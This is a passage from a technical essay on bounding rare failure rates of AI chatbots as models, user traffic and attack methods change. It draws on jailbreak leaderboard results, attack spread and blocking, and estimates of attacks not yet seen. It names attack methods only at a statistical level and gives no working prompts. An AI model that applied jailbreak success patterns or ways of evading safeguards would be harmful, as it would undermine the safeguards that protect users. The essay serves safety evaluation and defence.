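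The changes to Claude Code affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Users' own logs contained signs of this decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first.

To split a log properly, a developer needs each conversation's record to include the system prompt, the reasoning effort, the version of the surrounding software, the servers that handled the request and the safeguards that were active, as well as the model name. If one of these turns out to have been faulty, the developer can then separate the affected conversations.

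### Detecting silent changes from outside

A business that uses a model through an interface can't see these details, but it can test whether the model's answers have changed. *You've Changed* (2025) compares language features of two sets of generated text using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which can detect differences in the average, spread or shape of a feature's distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares samples of a model's answers directly, but needs so many requests that continuous monitoring becomes expensive.

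Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheaper method that needs only one word, or part of a word, from each answer. A language model gives every possible next word a score. If two words are far ahead of the rest and the gap between their scores is g, the model chooses the higher-scoring one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. When the two words are tied, g is 0 and each has a probability of 50%. Suppose a tiny change to the model raises g to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the word now ahead rises only to 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. If one word had been clearly ahead from the start, the model would have chosen it almost every time both before and after the change.

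The method therefore looks for inputs where the top words are nearly tied. It sends many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first word. Later it sends them again and checks whether the mix of first words has changed. If an input used to produce two words equally often and the model hasn't changed, the chance of getting the same word ten times in a row is 0.2%. On most commercial interfaces, finding suitable inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method detected changes about as well as methods that use the model's probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the output.

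When the business detects a change, its old evidence may no longer apply, but failures haven't necessarily become more common. Even a harmless change of hardware can alter the output. The test can also miss changes that matter. If the business had sent 100 test requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in early August 2025, fewer than one on average would have reached a wrong server. In spring 2026, testing Anthropic's interface for developers would not have revealed the problems in Claude Code, because that interface was unaffected.

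### What "probably no worse than before" is worth

The other way to use an old log is to argue that the new system is probably no worse than the old one. Reliability engineers do this with conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the worst case compatible with a few stated beliefs. Salako and Zhao used the same method for correlated tests.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this to a replacement system. Let c be the confidence that the new system fails no more often than the old one. Let p be an upper bound on the old failure rate, and d the assessor's doubt about that bound. Both beliefs hold together with probability at least w = c − d, in which case the new rate is also at most p. In the worst case, the new rate equals p with probability w and is some higher rate z with probability 1 − w. After n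 independent conversations without a failure, the expected failure rate is

[w × p(1 − p)^n + (1 − w) × z(1 − z)^n] / [w × (1 − p)^n + (1 − w) × (1 − z)^n]

The calculation uses the value of z that makes this as large as possible. That value is above p but not very high, because a z close to p would do little harm and the clean conversations would practically rule out a very high z.

For the example chatbot, p is 4.1 per million and d is 5%. The table gives the new model's worst-case expected failure rate for two levels of confidence that it is no worse than the old one.

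| Clean conversations with the new model | Failures per million, 70% confidence | Failures per million, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350,000 | 150,000 |
| 1,000 | 171 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

Without any test of the new model, the belief is nearly useless, because the remaining doubt includes the possibility that the model always fails. But 100,000 conversations without a failure, a single day of traffic, bring the expected rate close to the old bound. From those conversations alone, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 30 failures per million. The old log clearly helps, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because one is an expected rate and the other an upper bound.

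This also supports a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping" for driverless cars. This approach limits exposure at first and extends it as safe operation provides more evidence. At the table's 90% confidence, 1,000 clean conversations would justify another 10,000, with at most 0.65 expected failures. If those were also clean, another 100,000 would bring at most about one expected failure. The first 1,000 would have to come from somewhere safer than a release, such as a deployment simulation.

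More clean conversations can't bring the expected rate below 4.1 per million, because in the worst case the new model fails at exactly the old model's upper bound. After 2 million clean conversations, the rule of three applied to the new log alone gives 1.5 per million, so the old log no longer helps. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. One clean day with the new chatbot is little evidence about the next attack, and using the clustered bound of 13 per million for the old model would raise the minimum expected rate to 13 per million.

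More evidence from old conditions can weaken the case for safety in new ones. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers a driverless car that moves to a new city, where the developer wants 95% confidence in fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles. A developer who starts with 90% confidence in a rate 100 times lower needs 75.5 million miles without a death if there is no earlier record. A good record in the old city can reduce the miles needed in the new one. In the paper's examples, the reduction is largest at around 500 million old miles, and as the old record grows further, the required new miles eventually increase without limit. This happens because an extremely good record suggests that the old city was extremely safe for the car, and the developer's stated beliefs don't rule out that the new city is much worse when the old one was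 that safe.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) presents the most recent version of the method and applies it to a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and additional winter evidence helps less and less. The paper leaves changes to the car's software for future work.

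Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's likely failure rates as the starting assumption for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old model's rate was equally likely to be 1 or 30 per million. If the developer assumes the same for the new model, 100,000 conversations without a failure make a rate of 30 unlikely, and the expected rate falls to 2.5 per million. Now suppose the update would have improved a rate of 30 to 10 and left a rate of 1 unchanged. The new model is at least as good in both cases, but 100,000 conversations without a failure are much weaker evidence against a rate of 10 than against 30, so the expected rate is 3.6 per million.

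### Who has to justify the belief

The method calculates what follows from a belief that the new system is no worse than the old one, but the people making the safety claim have to justify that belief. According to Salako and colleagues, the strongest support comes from adding a safeguard that can only stop harmful actions, because the new system's failures are then a subset of the old ones. A chatbot developer could argue this after adding a filter to an unchanged model. Fixing known faults is weaker support because fixes sometimes introduce new faults, so confidence should depend on how often similar changes have made systems worse. Salako and colleagues also warn assessors not to choose whichever form of the belief gives the most favourable result.

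Retraining a model is harder to defend than either, because it can change behaviour on any input. Williams and colleagues list 27 comparisons between consecutive releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, covering nine categories of disallowed content. The measured rate rose in 14 of them, although a few of the changes were tiny. Judging from this record alone, a developer should be only about 50% confident that a new release will be no worse in a given category.

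A deployment simulation can give a better reason for confidence. It predicted that the rate would fall in 16 of the 27 comparisons, and the rate did fall in 11 of those 16 (69%). That record would support roughly the 70% column in the table, but not the 90% column. Nearly all of these categories were more common than the failures in the example log, and a developer has no comparable record for failures that occur a few times per million.

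The old log also has to show how the system failed. Salako and Muhammad show that recording only when software failed can make a safety claim dangerously optimistic, even if the assessor tries to use the record cautiously. For a system that decides when a car should brake, unnecessary braking and failing to brake are very different failures. A chatbot developer who counts harmful answers and needless refusals together has the same problem, because an update could reduce the total while making harmful answers more common.

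## What happens to the bound when users and uses change?

A chatbot's failure rate can rise even if the developer changes nothing, because some kinds of conversation fail more often than others and can become a larger share of traffic. Suppose the attack in the example log worked only in role-play conversations, which make up 1% of traffic. The 100,000 role-play conversations then contain 20 failures, a rate of 200 per million. The other 9.9 million contain ten, a rate of about 1 per million, and the overall rate is 3 per million. If role-play grew to 5% of traffic and the rate for each group stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to 11 per million. That is far above the bound of 4.1, which assumes independent failures, and not much below the bound of 13, which allows for bursts.

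### Reweighting by group

The calculation behind the figure of 11 is called post-stratification. If group k makes up a share w_k of traffic and fails at a rate θ_k, then

failure rate = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses this sum to combine failure rates from answers grouped by how confident a model grader was about them. To correct for a change in use, the developer takes the rates from the old log and the shares from new traffic. Finding the new shares takes little work, because someone only has to sort recent conversations by kind, not grade them.

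Reweighting also multiplies the uncertainty. If five times as many role-play users copied each new attack, an attack would cause about 100 failures instead of 20. If we still bounded attacks and single failures separately, the bound would rise from 13 per million to nearly 60.

The method needs overlap, meaning that the log must contain enough of every kind of conversation in the new traffic. Suppose the log has only 1,000 conversations in Swahili, all without failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3,000 failures per million for that group. If Swahili grew to 10% of traffic, it would add 300 per million to the overall bound.

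### Density ratios and large weights

Many differences between conversations don't fit into a few groups. The developer can instead give each logged conversation x its own weight, called a density ratio:

w(x) = frequency of x in new traffic / frequency of x in old traffic

The new failure rate is then the average of w(x) × failure(x) over the old log, where failure(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Importance sampling uses the same formula, but the tester chooses how often to draw each input. In the example, role-play conversations get a weight of 5%/1% = 5 and all others get 95%/99% ≈ 0.96, which again gives 11 per million.

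Nobody can count how often an exact conversation occurs, so analysts often train a classifier to tell old conversations from new ones. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) computes its weights this way. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a conversation a probability c of being new, the weight is c/(1 − c). A role-play conversation should have c = 0.83, which gives a weight of about 5.

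Only the weights of the 30 failed conversations enter the sum. If the classifier gave the 20 role-play failures c = 0.91 instead of 0.83, their weights would double and the estimate would rise from 11 to about 21 per million. A classifier can be accurate on the other 9,999,970 conversations and still make this mistake.

Unequal weights also shrink the effective sample size. The usual formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

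effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

A small effective sample size means that a few cases carry most of the weight, as *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) explains. For the example log, Kish's formula gives 8.6 million conversations, a loss of only 14%. But *balance* (2023), a paper on survey-weighting software, notes that the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. Here the conversations with large weights fail most often. Counting 20 failures five times each makes the estimate about as uncertain as one from 24 equally weighted failures, even before allowing for bursts. At 11 failures per million, 24 failures correspond to about 2.2 million conversations, so the true effective sample size is about a quarter of what Kish's formula gives.

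The error is usually smaller when the outcome is common. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares three shifts with the same Kish effective sample size. The formula gave the right variance for one shift, but the true variance was 12% higher than the formula's for another and 27% lower for the third.

Weighted estimates quickly become less reliable as the old data cover less of the new population. In an example in *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017), the variance of the weights grows exponentially as this overlap shrinks. A sample can also miss the observation that matters most to the estimate, without any warning. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports a test in which researchers drew 1,024 responses at a time from altered versions of a model and weighted them to estimate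 the original model's failure rates. At one setting the median error was a factor of only 1.33, but one of the 35 estimates was 283 times too low because its batch lacked a response that had supplied 99.1% of the estimate at the neighbouring setting.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira's proposal to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1 when training models. A power of one half would give the role-play conversations a weight of 2.2 and an estimate of about 5.5 per million. The estimate would vary less but would be half the true rate, so this is a poor choice for someone who needs an upper bound.

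### Who asks, and how often a request fails

Reweighting corrects for a change in what people ask, known as covariate shift. It assumes that any given request fails as often as before. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, separate the two kinds of change with a formula that, for groups, comes to

change in rate = sum of (new share − old share) × old rate + sum of new share × (new rate − old rate)

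The first sum is the effect of changes in who asks, and the second is the effect of changes in how often a given request fails. Suppose role-play grows to 5% of traffic while a better filter halves the role-play failure rate to 100 per million. The first sum is +8 per million and the second is −5, so the overall rate doubles from 3 to 6 per million, although the chatbot has become safer for role-play users and no worse for anyone else.

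A small drop in average accuracy can also hide a large decline for some people. Singh and colleagues give the example of a medical model whose accuracy is 85% in one hospital and 83% in another. Their method therefore tests whether performance has become much worse for any subgroup above a chosen size. This test needs enough failures in each subgroup, and the example log has only 30 failures in total.

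Cai and colleagues point out that failure rates for the same request can be compared only where old and new requests overlap. They therefore split a change in the failure rate into three parts, one of which covers inputs that were rare or absent in the old data. In one of their examples, a model that predicted whether people had jobs was 70% accurate in West Virginia but only 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland might have more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict, the same kinds of people might be more or less likely to have jobs there, or it might have kinds of people who were rare in the West Virginia data. The table applies the same three-part split to a chatbot.

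| What changes | Does reweighting the old log work? | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar kind of conversation becomes more common | Yes, if the log contains enough of it | New shares |
| The same requests fail more often | No | New graded conversations |
| People start using the chatbot for something new | No, because the log has nothing to reweight | Tests of the new use |
| The mix changes within a group | Only if the log records the difference | Finer groups or new graded conversations |

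*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds the same limit for surveys in which language models stand in for consumers. Reweighting can correct the mix of simulated respondents, but the result stays biased if real people with the same characteristics answer differently from the simulated ones.

The last row of the table is easy to overlook. The 200 failures per million in role-play could come from 2% of role-play conversations failing at 10,000 per million. If the share of these conversations rose from 2% to 4%, the failure rate for role-play would double. An analyst who knew only that the conversations were role-play would conclude that the chatbot had become less safe, even though no request would be failing more often.

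### How the use of chatbots has changed

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used language models to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. They found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, and that the topics changed too. The last column of the table also gives the weight a message from 2024 would need to represent traffic a year later.

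| Topic | Share in July 2024 | Share a year later | New share divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 1.0 |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 1.7 |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% | 3.5 |

Most of the shift away from work came from people changing how they used ChatGPT after joining, rather than from new users. The earliest users' share of non-work messages closely followed the overall share. A developer who checked only who was signing up would have missed most of this change. The product also affected use, since the share of use involving images jumped in April 2025, after OpenAI released new image generation.

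Total traffic grew almost sixfold over the year, from 451 million to 2.6 billion messages a day. Even if every kind of message had kept the same failure rate and share of traffic, the number of failures would have grown almost sixfold, and so would any realistic prediction bound.

Chatterji and colleagues left out deleted conversations, banned accounts, self-reported minors and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. That was sensible for a study of ordinary use, but some of those groups may matter most when estimating a failure rate, and the table can't show whether their share grew.

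Sharma and colleagues also tracked the potential for distortion in Claude conversations over time. Their main sample covered only one week, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so they used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

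The shift in topics explains at most part of this increase. The six riskiest topics became more common, but the rate also rose within them. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to the new models, partly because it built up over several months instead of appearing at once.

Users also showed signs of vulnerability more often in the rated conversations. In the main sample, about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that people's lives had become so much harder within a year. Users may have grown more comfortable talking about their problems, or different people may have started giving ratings.

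Better models could have caused part of the increase by making fewer simple mistakes. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 with potential for distortion and 400 that users rated only because of a basic error. If half of those errors disappear, 200 conversations go unrated, and the same 50 make up 6.25% of the ratings instead of 5%. Ratings are therefore a poor basis for estimating a trend in a failure rate. Grading a random sample every month and storing it would remove this problem, but it still couldn't separate a change in the model from a change in what people ask within each topic.

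The two studies show how much a rate can differ between products. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations, while programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. If none of Claude's software conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, the rate in the other conversations would be 0.127%. Reweighting to ChatGPT's share of programming would raise the overall rate from 0.076% to about 0.12%. This assumes that the other topics keep their relative shares, that programming's share of ChatGPT messages is close to its share of conversations, and that ChatGPT responds as Claude does.

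### Bounds for a shift that nobody can measure

A developer who can't measure the shift may be able to limit it. Suppose no kind of conversation becomes more than Γ times as common as it was in the log. Each kind then contributes at most Γ times as many failures per million as before, so

new failure rate ≤ Γ × old failure rate

With Γ = 5, a rate of 3 per million can rise to at most 15 per million. It reaches 15 only if every kind of conversation that fails becomes five times as common. The same factor applies to upper bounds, so the bound of 4.1 for independent failures becomes about 20, and the bound of 13 that allows for bursts becomes 65.

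A more familiar way to measure a shift is the total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in share. When role-play grows from 1% to 5%, the distance is (4% + 4%)/2 = 4%. The failure rate can rise by at most this distance, which is 40,000 per million. This limit is correct but useless, because it allows for every added conversation failing. To guarantee a rise of at most 3 per million, the distance could be no more than 3 per million, equivalent to replacing 30 conversations in the whole log.

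A limit on the variance of the weights is better but still far too weak. The failure rate can rise by at most the square root of (variance of the weights × old failure rate). In the example, the variance is 0.16, so the rate could rise by up to about 700 per million. The table gives all four limits for the same shift, assuming an old rate of exactly 3 per million.

| What the developer knows about the shift | Highest possible new rate per million |
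|---|---|
| Role-play grows from 1% to 5%, and failure rates within groups stay the same | 11 |
| No kind of conversation becomes more than five times as common | 15 |
| The variance of the weights is 0.16 | 700 |
| The total-variation distance is 4% | 40,003 |

The multiplicative limit suits rare failures because it scales with the old rate, whereas total variation adds the same amount however rare the failures were. But the factor is hard to justify. None of the ChatGPT topics in the earlier table grew more than about 3.5-fold in a year, so a factor of five would have held for them. However, the factor has to hold for every kind of conversation, however narrow. If the 40 conversations that used the attack in the example log became 100 times as common, they would be only 0.04% of traffic. Role-play would grow from 1% to about 1.04%, which nobody would notice, while the failure rate would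 rise to about 200 per million. People copying a working attack could easily cause this increase.

The limit also says nothing about uses that the log doesn't contain, because any growth from zero is infinite. A developer can handle these separately. If new uses make up a share ε of traffic and fail at a rate of at most u, then

new failure rate ≤ (1 − ε) × Γ × old failure rate + ε × u

If 1% of traffic is new and the developer knows nothing about it, u is 1 and the second term is 10,000 per million. Testing the new use with 100,000 independent, realistic conversations and finding no failures would lower u to 30 per million and the second term to 0.3 per million. A modest test of a new feature before release can lower the bound far more than another year of logging the old traffic.

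### How far back to look

If use changes gradually, recent conversations represent current traffic better than old ones, but there are fewer of them. Suppose the failure rate changes by d per day and the developer averages the last k days. The average lags behind today's rate by about dk/2. If v is the variance of the rate measured on a single day, the variance of the average is v/k. The squared lag plus the variance is smallest when

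k = (2v/d²)^(1/3)

If failures are independent and occur in 3 per million conversations, with 100,000 conversations a day, v is 30. If the rate then rises by 0.03 per million each day, enough to double in 100 days, the best window is about 41 days. When failures come in bursts, each day of data is less informative, so the best window is longer. With the design effect of 13.7 from the example log, v is 411 and the best window is 97 days, almost the whole log.

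An upper bound on today's rate has to include the lag. With 0.3 failures a day, the exact Poisson bound plus the lag, dk/2, is 7.9 per million for a ten-day window, 5.5 for 40 days and 5.6 for 100 days. Here, choosing too short a window raises the bound more than choosing one that is too long. The developer should fix the window before looking at the results, since choosing the one with the lowest bound would reduce coverage.

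The formula works only if the developer knows d and the change is steady. After a sudden change, such as a new feature, the window needs to start on the day of the change. OpenAI found that rates in a typical category varied more from week to week within a release than between releases, which suggests that steady drift may be uncommon.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, give a rule for choosing a window without knowing d. The rule computes an average and an error margin for every window that ends today. If a long window's average differs from a shorter window's by more than their combined margins, the rule treats the excess as evidence that the older data are misleading. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of excess and margin. Han and colleagues prove that the resulting error is within a constant and a logarithmic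 factor of the best window's. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) presents a later method that achieves optimal error rates without using a window.

The rule's error margins are too wide for rare failures because they hold for any outcome between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence, the margin for a single day of 100,000 conversations includes a fixed 250 per million, regardless of the data. Suppose the example chatbot's failure rate had risen from 3 to 30 per million for the last 30 days. The rule would still use the full 100 days and estimate about 11 per million. A comparison of Poisson counts would easily detect the change, with about 90 failures in the last 30 days and 21 in the 70 days before. But if the attack had happened on the last day of the log, the same comparison would treat that one burst as a lasting change. The theory behind the rule can't distinguish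 the two either, because it also assumes that conversations are independent.

### Estimating failures without new labels

Grading takes time, so a developer may want to estimate the new failure rate from ungraded conversations. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou explain why this is impossible without assumptions. The model can fail at very different rates in two months that contain exactly the same requests, so the requests alone don't determine the failure rate.

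One common assumption is covariate shift, which makes reweighting valid. Another is label shift, under which failures become more or less common but look the same as before. A grader with two possible labels then keeps the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, so the Rogan-Gladen correction applies, though it is unstable when failures are rare. Chen and colleagues allow the outcome and a few input features to change together, provided the other features keep the same relationship to them. Their method reduced errors in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. It fails if too many features change, or if the others don't carry enough information to identify the change.

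A correction based on the wrong assumption can be worse than no correction. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They simulated two ways recorded activity could fall. In one, less active users became more common. In the other, a data fault replaced half of the users' activity records with zeros. They then estimated the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1.

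| What caused the fall in recorded activity | Error if the analyst assumes no change | Error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| A data fault | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Reweighting worked very well when the users had changed but made the estimate worse whenever the data were faulty. The same could happen with a chatbot if a broken topic classifier started labelling role-play as ordinary conversation. The share of role-play would appear to fall, and reweighting would lower the estimated failure rate even though use hadn't changed. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend recording faults in the data pipeline separately and reproducing them on old, labelled data.

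Other methods assume that a model's performance changes smoothly as its inputs change. In *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, Landers (2026) bounds how much a fixed model's error can vary over time, using how fast the inputs move and how sensitive the model is to changes in that direction. Landers tested the bound on data such as gas-sensor readings. The smoothness assumption is harder to defend for a chatbot, because rewording a request can greatly change its elicitation probability.

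Estimates that adjust for changed inputs can also be too imprecise for rare failures. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector to estimate what share of incoming images are unlike the training data, then combines the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images in those proportions. This beat conventional evaluation on five datasets, with typical errors between 0.01 and 0.1. But an error of 0.01 is 10,000 per million, over 3,000 times the example chatbot's failure rate. For failures this rare, a developer would do better to use such a detector to find the conversations that differ most from earlier ones, and have people grade those first.

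## What happens when attack methods change?

Attackers look for requests that make a chatbot fail, whereas most changes in traffic, such as more people using it to plan holidays, have nothing to do with its weaknesses. Attackers search for methods that aren't in the log, copy the ones that work, and drop the ones the developer has blocked. The failure rate then depends on how hard they try and how quickly the developer responds, so it can change a great deal even if the model stays the same.

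As Kaur puts it, a harm rate depends on both the model and how people try to elicit the harm. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models, trying 1,000 random combinations of publicly documented attack methods and 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance on each. It called a combination a universal jailbreak if the combination got past the safeguards for more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that 63 of the random combinations (6%) and 385 of the expert ones (77%) were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 2% and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Logs of mostly unskilled attacks could therefore greatly understate how often skilled attackers would succeed against the same model.

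Attackers also choose between products. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. A chatbot's failure rate therefore depends partly on its competitors' safeguards. If a competitor with weaker safeguards improves them, attackers may return to the chatbot, and its developer could not predict this from its own logs.

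### Blocking biases the log both ways

Suppose the developer blocked each of the eleven methods in the example log the day after it first worked. All 30 failures then came through methods that no longer work. The future failure rate is zero if attackers never find another method and 3 per million again if they keep finding methods at the same pace, but the log is identical in either case.

Even after the developer has fixed their cause, the failures in the example log are its only evidence of how often new attack methods appear. Deleting them would leave no failures, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3 per million. A developer who fixed every known method and deleted the failures it caused could report that bound every 100 days, however many failures had occurred.

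A block can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that stops one reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. Anthropic says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. In general, though, the remaining 1% matters if attackers try more often. In the example log, 40 conversations used the attack and 20 of them failed. A 99% block would reduce those 20 failures to 0.2 on average, but a hundred times as many attempts would bring the average back to 20.

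A period in which no attack spreads is just as ambiguous. If attacks that spread arrive once per 100 days on average, 74% of 30-day periods contain none. If a new safeguard halved their frequency, 86% would contain none. Someone who thought the safeguard was equally likely to have halved the frequency or had no effect should therefore be only 54% confident that it worked after 30 days without such an attack. The developer can learn more by also logging failed attempts, since a month with hundreds of failed attempts is much better evidence that the safeguard works than a month with no attempts. But the log includes only the attempts that the developer recognises.

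The grader may also start to miss failures. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of attack prompts and harmless requests from 2023. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A detector retrained weekly on its own labels missed only 0.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but this approach fails when a method is completely new. They simulated part of the timeline from votes on a website where people shared methods, and assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector. If attackers did adapt, the detector could become outdated sooner.

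### The Good-Turing estimate

A developer who knows which method caused each failure can estimate how many further failures will come from methods not yet in the log. The standard tool for this is the Good-Turing estimate.

Suppose failures are independent and each one comes through method i with probability p_i. After N failures, method i is still missing from the log with probability (1 − p_i)^N. The chance that the next failure comes through an unseen method is therefore, on average,

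sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)^N

Method i appears exactly once with probability N × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(N − 1), because any of the N failures could be the one. Let f₁ be the number of methods that appear exactly once. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by N gives the average of f₁/N:

sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)^(N − 1)

The two sums differ only by one factor of (1 − p_i) in each term, so f₁/N is a good estimate of the chance that the next failure comes through a new method. In the example log, ten methods each appear once among 30 failures, so the estimate is one third. At 3 failures per million, unseen methods would account for about 1 per million.

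We get the same answer if we set aside each of the 30 failures in turn and check whether its method appears among the other 29. Ten of the failures have a method that doesn't appear among the others.

The estimate is imprecise with so few failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

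1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For 30 failures and 95% confidence, this is 0.96, so the guarantee allows almost any share from 0 to 100%. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2,600 failures, or nearly 24 years of the example chatbot's traffic. Typical errors are smaller. Robbins showed that the mean squared error is below 1/N, so for 30 failures the root-mean-square error is below about 18 percentage points. Both results assume that failures are independent.

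Böhme brought the estimate to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats a program's behaviours like species in ecology. A testing tool generates inputs at random, and the share of inputs whose behaviour has appeared exactly once estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if testing has found no errors, this estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because an error would be a new behaviour. For example, if ten behaviours appeared exactly once in 10 million tests, the estimated residual risk would be at most 1 per million. Unlike the rule of three's 0.3 per million, this figure has no stated confidence level.

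*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the estimate to arbitrary facts in a model's training data. The share of facts that appear only once estimates how often a new question will be about a fact missing from the data. The estimate suits facts better than attacks, because noticing a fact doesn't make it rarer.

### Why sharing and blocking spoil the estimate

If the attack in the example log had spread further and caused 200 failures instead of 20, the Good-Turing estimate would be 10/210, or about 5%, instead of 33%. If the developer had blocked the attack after the first failure it caused, all eleven methods would have appeared once and the estimate would be 100%. The same undiscovered methods would remain in all three cases, so the estimate here mostly reflects how quickly the developer responded.

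Good-Turing also assumes that known methods keep causing failures at the same rate. Once the developer has blocked all eleven known methods, every further failure must come through a new one. The estimate counts only the first failure through a method as new. All 20 failures from the attack came through a method that nobody had used before that day, so 19 of them don't count as new, but a forecast for the next 100 days needs to include them.

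The result also depends on what counts as a separate method. If an analyst decided that the ten single failures were five methods used twice each, no method would have appeared exactly once and the estimate would be zero. Such a disagreement arose shortly after the launch of Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that someone claimed to have broken the model's safeguards and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak.

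Counting new attack methods per unit of time is more useful than counting failures. The example log has eleven new methods in 100 days, whether the largest attack caused 20 failures or 200.

### A model of arrivals, blocking and spread

The alternative to extrapolating the old failure rate is to build a scenario from three inputs:

expected failures = new methods × average days until blocked × failures per day

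For the example chatbot, suppose one attack method that spreads appears every 100 days, works for five days and causes 20 failures on each of them, or 100 in total. Adding ten single failures through other methods makes 110, or 11 per million conversations. This is nearly four times the logged rate, entirely because the attack in the log lasted only one day.

The table sets one input at a time to a pessimistic value. The figure of 5.6 methods is the upper bound on attacks calculated earlier, 60 days represents a weakness that is hard to fix, and 100 failures a day is an assumption.

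| Input changed | Usual value | Pessimistic value | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11 |
| New methods that spread, per 100 days | 1 | 5.6 | 57 |
| Days until blocked | 5 | 60 | 121 |
| Failures per day while open | 20 | 100 | 51 |

The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling any one doubles the failures from spreading methods. Blocking time matters most here because it has the widest range. A few slow fixes can dominate the average blocking time. If nine methods in ten take five days to block and the tenth takes 60, the average is 10.5 days, and the slow tenth accounts for more than half of it.

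The time it takes to block an attack method matters even more if use of the method grows in the meantime. If an attack causes 20 failures on the first day and grows by 50% daily, it causes 264 failures in five days but about 2,270 in ten. Doubling the blocking time therefore multiplies the failures by more than eight, while doubling the number of new methods would only double them.

Developers can easily underestimate how long it takes to block an attack method if they average only the methods they have blocked. Suppose they blocked three methods after one, two and three days, and two others have been open for 30 days each so far. The blocked methods took an average of two days. But all five methods have been open for a total of 66 days, and dividing that by the three blocks gives an estimate of 22 days to block a method, if the daily chance of a block is constant. This is a simple case of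 survival analysis, the study of how long things last when some haven't ended yet. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) lists several studies that use it for software bugs and vulnerabilities.

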